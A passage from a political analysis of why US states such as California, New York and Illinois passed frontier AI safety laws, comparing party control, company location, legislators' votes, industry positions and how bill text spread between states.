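Party leaders and allies may have influenced legislators more than voters, since legislators notice who supports and opposes a bill. A later question in the joint poll gave voters this information. It listed Elon Musk, a large union and most of the legislature among the supporters, and Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor among the critics. On this question, 50% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans sided with the supporters, compared with 68% and 53% who supported the bill in the first question, so the gap shrank from 15 points to 3. Democrats who saw Pelosi among the critics and Republicans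 who saw Musk among the supporters could not easily tell which position belonged to their party. The names may not have caused all of the change, however, because the later question also contained new arguments and respondents were asked which side they agreed with more.

Donors are a weaker explanation for the party gap. The American Prospect examined the largest career contributors to Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, three Democrats in Congress who opposed SB 1047. Leading AI companies, AI investors and their employees had given them more than $2.7 million, and software companies in groups opposed to the bill another $1.5 million. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley, where such donations are normal, so the donations don't prove that money changed their minds. If they did change their minds because of money, that would help explain why some Democrats broke with their voters,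 but it would also have narrowed the party gap.

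## Does party ideology or the companies' location explain where these bills arose and passed?

Party control is a better guide than company location to where frontier bills became law. Democrats ran the government in all three states that enacted one, including Illinois, which is not home to any leading AI developer. Location helps explain where the first major bill came from, since its sponsor, Scott Wiener, represented San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered.

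Neither party ideology nor the companies' location explains much on its own. Most Democratic states have no frontier law, and Republicans wrote frontier bills in states with no leading developer. Where bills arose and passed also depended heavily on a few authors and advocacy groups who carried similar text from state to state.

### What each explanation predicts

If party ideology is the explanation, Democratic states should introduce and pass these bills whether or not they have AI companies, and Republican states should decline to even when they have them, because Democrats are generally more willing to regulate business.

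Having AI companies nearby could make a state either more or less likely to regulate them. Legislators who live near the developers may hear about the dangers early, which would lead the companies' home states to act first whichever party runs them. Or they may want to protect local jobs and tax revenue, which would lead those states to resist. This makes the location explanation too easy to fit to events. For example, it could account for both the California legislature's passage of SB 1047 and the governor's veto.

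### Eight states compared

The table shows party control when legislators considered each state's main bill. For Texas and Washington, it shows control in 2025 and 2026.

| State | Party control | Leading developers | Main frontier bill | Lead sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Democratic | Headquarters of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | SB 1047, then SB 53 | Democrat | Vetoed in 2024; enacted in 2025 |
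| New York | Democratic | Large offices, no headquarters | RAISE Act | Democrat | Enacted in 2025 |
| Illinois | Democratic | No headquarters | SB 315 | Democrat | Enacted in 2026 |
| Massachusetts | Democratic | No headquarters | Safety-plan bill | Democrat | Before the Senate in July 2026; no law by October |
| Washington | Democratic | Headquarters of Microsoft and Amazon | None prominent | None | No law |
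| Michigan | Divided | No headquarters | HB 4668 | Republican | Stalled in the House |
| Utah | Republican | No headquarters | HB 286 | Republican | Died in 2026 |
| Texas | Republican | Large data centers | None prominent | None | No law |

California fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right. Illinois is the clearest case for party control, though most Republicans there voted for the bill. Democrats mattered mainly because they chose which bills came up for a vote.

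New York is ambiguous. No developer has its headquarters there, but Google employs thousands of people in Manhattan, and the RAISE Act's Assembly author represented part of the borough.

Washington has had no prominent frontier bill, even though ideology and early knowledge of the technology both predict one in a Democratic state with two large AI companies. The wish to protect local employers could explain this, as could the state's short legislative sessions, which last only 60 days in even-numbered years.

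Other Democratic states have moved slowly. According to Brennen, Connecticut adopted the whistleblower protections from the California and New York model but not the safety plans or incident reports. A New Jersey bill would make companies test their AI for safety and report the results to the state, according to the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that favors light regulation.

The Utah and Michigan bills are evidence that Democrats are not the only ones who want these laws. They are weaker evidence about whether party affects passage, because neither reached a floor vote.

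Among Republican states, Texas comes closest to being a home state for AI companies. It has very large AI data centers and the headquarters of Elon Musk's Tesla and SpaceX. In 2025 it passed a general AI law that set up a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies can test products under looser rules. Utah already had one, according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*. The absence of a Texas frontier law in 2026 is weak evidence about ideology, because the state holds no regular session in even-numbered years, as CSMaP's *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (2025) points out. Texas legislators therefore had no regular session in which to respond to the California and New York laws before January 2027.

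In Tennessee, a Republican leader in the state House sponsored a frontier bill even though Musk's AI company, xAI, has a huge data center in Memphis. But legislators may worry less about losing a data center than about losing a headquarters, because data centers employ few people once they are running.

### How much can three laws prove?

All three states that have passed frontier laws are among the 16 that Democrats fully controlled in 2026. If three of the fifty states were picked at random, the chance that all three would come from that group is about 3%. Party control therefore probably matters, even though the other 13 states have not passed such a law.

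A similar calculation for location depends on how we classify New York. If only California and Washington count as home states, there is about a 12% chance that at least one of three randomly chosen states would be a home state, which is weak evidence for location. If New York also counts, two of the three enacting states are home states, and the chance of getting at least two falls below 1%. Counting New York therefore makes location look like a stronger explanation than party.

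These calculations also wrongly treat the states as independent. Illinois legislators could copy from California and New York, so the third law is not a fully independent test of either explanation.

No Republican-run state has the main headquarters of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, so the most useful comparison isn't available. If one of them were based in Dallas, we could see whether Texas Republicans regulated it, protected it or ignored it. Because the companies' main home state is run by Democrats, we can't use it to separate the effect of party from the effect of location.

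### What political scientists have found

Research on state AI laws covers many more cases, but most of them have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 bills introduced from January 2023 to October 2025 to find which combinations of conditions went with many or few bills. States with many bills were usually either Democratic-leaning with younger populations or wealthy with Democratic governors. California, New York, Illinois, Washington, Maryland and New Jersey met both descriptions. Republican-leaning states tended to have few bills.

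This supports the ideological explanation for AI bills in general, but it can't rule out location. Denford and colleagues considered age, income, poverty, the governor's party and the voters' party, but not whether a state had AI companies. A large technology industry raises a state's income, so some of the apparent effect of wealth could come from the industry. Their results also cover the introduction of bills, not their passage.

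Passage can follow a different pattern. Texas, Maryland and Georgia passed the most AI legislation over five years, while California was not in the top ten, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found that more AI bills failed in richer states, and at higher rates. It also found that states with more educated populations tended to introduce more ambitious bills, which divided the groups involved. California's SB 1047 fits that description.

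Party seems to have had little effect on whether a state passed any AI law in 2026. By July 1, about 69% of states under full Democratic control had passed one, compared with 61% of those under full Republican control, according to Brennen's figures. Party seems to matter much more for frontier laws than for AI laws as a whole.

Scholars also disagree about how to read the earlier evidence. In Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy*, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi said that states under unified Democratic government tended to adopt AI policy. But according to Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized*, research by Parinandi and three co-authors found that an individual legislator's party and ideology mattered. In their summary, unified party government did not appear to explain adoption, while unemployment and inflation did.

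Jacobson and colleagues offer the most useful account of how a new issue becomes partisan. They surveyed 129 state legislators' offices in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four possible triggers of party conflict:

- how people define the problem
- which policy tools a bill uses
- who campaigns for or against it
- which existing area of policy it becomes part of

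SB 1047 had at least two of these triggers. It originally proposed a new state regulator, something Republicans often dislike, and its supporters and opponents included groups with clear party leanings.

The fourth trigger helps explain the Republican bills. Jacobson and colleagues use "subsystem shopping" to mean attaching a new issue to whichever policy area offers the best political prospects. Doug Fiefia in Utah and the Tennessee sponsors did something similar when they combined catastrophic risk with child safety.

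The study also found that academics could help maintain bipartisan support. But in California, SB 53 lost nearly all its Republican support in the state Senate even though Newsom's working group of academics had shaped the bill.

The survey took place before anyone had written a major frontier bill. Only about 2% of invited legislators took part, and none were from California or Texas. The survey is better evidence of how legislators approached AI before the parties had taken sides than of what they think about frontier bills.

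### Did Democrats near the companies oppose SB 1047?

California is a better test of location because its legislators belong to the same chamber and voted on the same text. If legislators mainly wanted to protect local companies, Democrats from San Francisco and Silicon Valley should have been the most likely to oppose SB 1047.

Assembly Democrats from the area around the companies were no less likely than other Democrats to vote for the bill. Nine Assembly districts, all held by Democrats, include part of San Francisco, San Mateo County or Santa Clara County, where the largest developers have their headquarters. Eight of the nine members voted yes, including those for San Francisco, Mountain View and Menlo Park, and Evan Low voted no. Among Democrats from the rest of the state, 38 of 53 voted yes. Counting only members who voted, support was 89% near the companies and 86% elsewhere.

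The other six Democratic opponents came from all over the state. The table compares all seven Democrats using votes from the same day, as recorded in the California State Assembly's journal. The last column covers 14 other bills that at least eight Republicans opposed.

| Democrat who voted no | Area represented | Vote on SB 942, on AI detection tools | Yes votes on 14 bills that divided the parties |
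|---|---|---|---|
| Jasmeet Bains | Kern County | Did not vote | 11 |
| Jacqui Irwin | Thousand Oaks | Yes | 12 |
| Evan Low | Silicon Valley | Yes | 14 |
| Kevin McCarty | Sacramento | Yes | 14 |
| Cottie Petrie-Norris | Irvine | Yes | 13 |
| Luz Rivas | San Fernando Valley | Yes | 14 |
| Avelino Valencia | Anaheim | Yes | 12 |

These seven usually voted with their party. They voted yes 92% of the time on the 14 bills, compared with 96% for Democrats who supported SB 1047, and Low, McCarty and Rivas voted with their party every time. All seven also supported some AI regulation, voting that afternoon for the bill on election deepfakes.

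Seven more Democrats were present but did not vote on SB 1047: Tasha Boerner, Wendy Carrillo, Corey Jackson, Stephanie Nguyen, Sharon Quirk-Silva, Freddie Rodriguez and Carlos Villapudua. None of them represented the Bay Area. They voted yes 91% of the time on the same 14 bills.

Irwin's committee work may explain her vote better than her district does. She had questioned the bill closely as a member of the privacy committee. On the afternoon she voted against it, she also presented SB 892, which would have set standards for the state's own purchases of AI systems. She apparently wanted some AI rules but had doubts about the ones in this bill.

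Career plans may have influenced three of the others. Low and Rivas were running for Congress, and McCarty for mayor of Sacramento. But Laura Friedman, a Los Angeles Democrat also running for Congress, voted yes.

The role of donations is harder to judge. Technology money is common in California politics and could be just as common among the bill's supporters as among the seven opponents. A fair test would therefore compare what technology companies and their employees gave to Democrats on both sides of the vote.

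California's Democrats in Congress behaved very differently. Nine of the state's 40 House Democrats publicly opposed SB 1047 that August, eight in the joint letter and Nancy Pelosi in a separate statement. The nine included four of the six House Democrats who represented part of San Francisco, San Mateo County or Santa Clara County, but only five of the other 34.

The companies' location therefore seems to have mattered in Congress but not in the Assembly. This may be partly because members of Congress had an institutional interest in federal rules. Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, for example, was the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles science and technology. Assembly members had no such reason to wait for federal rules, they worked alongside Wiener, and their speaker voted for the bill.

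The companies' location may have influenced Newsom more than the Assembly, because a governor is responsible for the whole state's economy. He noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He still signed SB 53 a year later, so concern for the industry did not make him oppose every frontier AI law.

### How the companies' positions changed

The leading AI companies did not act as a bloc, and some became much friendlier to state laws between 2024 and 2026. A dash in the table means the position is unclear.

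| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then cautiously favorable | Supported | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Welcomed it after the signing | Supported |
| Google | Objected | – | – |
| Meta | Objected | Called it a positive step after the signing | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Praised parts but objected to regulating development | – |
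| TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Criticized the audits |

In 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to narrow SB 1047. After he amended it, the company told Newsom in an August 21 letter that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill. It argued that the federal government should handle the most serious AI risks and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

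In New York, the industry campaigned mainly against the first version of the RAISE Act. After Hochul negotiated a milder text, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law but repeated that they wanted federal rules.

The content of the bills explains much of this change. SB 53 mostly required practices that the companies had already promised to follow. In the release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, Wiener's office presented the bill as a way to turn voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law and create "a level playing field". A company that already pays for safety testing benefits if its competitors must describe theirs too. According to the Assembly privacy committee's September 2025 analysis, developers also benefit because SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from writing their own frontier AI rules.

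But strictness can't explain OpenAI's support for Illinois's bill, which required outside audits that SB 53 did not. By then two large states already had similar laws. For a company that must comply in California anyway, a third law with nearly the same definitions adds relatively little work, mainly for the audits.

Investors had less reason to change their minds because they own shares in many young companies that might one day fall under the rules. Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should deal with harmful uses inside their borders. They also argued that proposals in California and New York risked violating the constitutional limits on state laws that burden interstate commerce. Since they objected to proposals in two states with very different relationships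 to the industry, they were not simply defending local jobs in California.

Trade groups changed their positions less than the two AI companies did, perhaps because their many members can agree more easily on opposition. Their stated positions can also predate a bill's latest amendments. The Assembly privacy committee cautioned in its September 2025 analysis that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on SB 53 after the early September amendments.

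### How the text spread between states

*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set". The three laws share their scope, definitions and main duties. California's focuses on transparency, New York's adds an oversight office, and Illinois's adds audits.

The texts show much copying. In mid-2025, the RAISE Act, Michigan's bill and a draft of SB 53 all set the casualty threshold for a catastrophe at about 100. After California lowered its threshold to 50, Utah's and Tennessee's bills and New York's amended law also used 50. New York's amended penalties also appear in the Illinois, Utah and Tennessee texts.

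New York borrowed first from California's SB 1047 and then from SB 53, while Republican states borrowed from both Democratic states. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes New York as having replicated California's law. That is true of the amended RAISE Act, but the legislature passed the first version in June 2025, before Wiener added safety duties to SB 53.

Advocacy groups probably spread much of this text between states. Economic Security California Action and Encode, an AI advocacy group founded by young activists, sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that helps develop and promote a bill, which is a larger role than signing a letter of support. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53 and worked on the Republican bills in Utah, Michigan and Tennessee.

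Copying seriously weakens both explanations, because a frontier bill can appear in a state simply because an advocate found a willing legislator there, even if local voters and companies had little to do with it. Advocates could find such legislators in either party. The bills they helped write became law only where Democrats were in charge, which suggests that party mattered more to whether bills passed than to where they were introduced.

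### Legislatures, authors and governors

Frontier bills take time and expertise to write, so Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* points to "legislative professionalism", which includes staff numbers and session length. California and New York have two of the most professional legislatures in the country, and Illinois's also works for much of the year. Utah's meets for 45 days, which gave Fiefia little time to save his bill once the White House objected.

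Professional legislatures may make a frontier law easier to pass, but they do not guarantee one, since Michigan and Massachusetts have professional legislatures and no frontier law. Special AI committees are even less decisive. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states that had set one up, 18 of which had published reports, but only three states have frontier laws. The paper also cites research linking such committees to consumer protection laws.

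Individual sponsors are probably just as important, though their influence is harder to measure. Wiener wrote both California bills, introducing SB 53 a few months after the governor vetoed the first. Alex Bores and Doug Fiefia had both worked in the technology industry before they entered politics. Fiefia, who had worked at Google, represents a suburb of Salt Lake City, so knowledge of the industry may have mattered more than living in its home state. The list of states with early frontier bills might look different if Wiener had represented Fresno instead of San Francisco, or if Fiefia had stayed at Google.

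A bill's strictness explains why some versions failed, but not why bills appeared in some states and not others. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed a milder bill, and Hochul insisted on a milder text. Of the three enacted laws, only the one Pritzker signed requires outside audits, and his state has fewer frontier AI jobs to lose. This is consistent with governors being more cautious about regulating companies based in their own states, but it is only one comparison, and by then two of the leading companies supported Pritzker's bill.

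A governor's national ambitions could also matter. Newsom and Pritzker have both attracted speculation about running for president, and signing a law that Trump's advisers disliked helped each of them draw a contrast with Trump. But Newsom also had national ambitions when he vetoed SB 1047. Ambition can also lead Republicans toward AI regulation. WBHM's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* notes that Hochul and Ron DeSantis, the Florida Republican who ran for president in 2024, sound similar when they talk about restraining AI.
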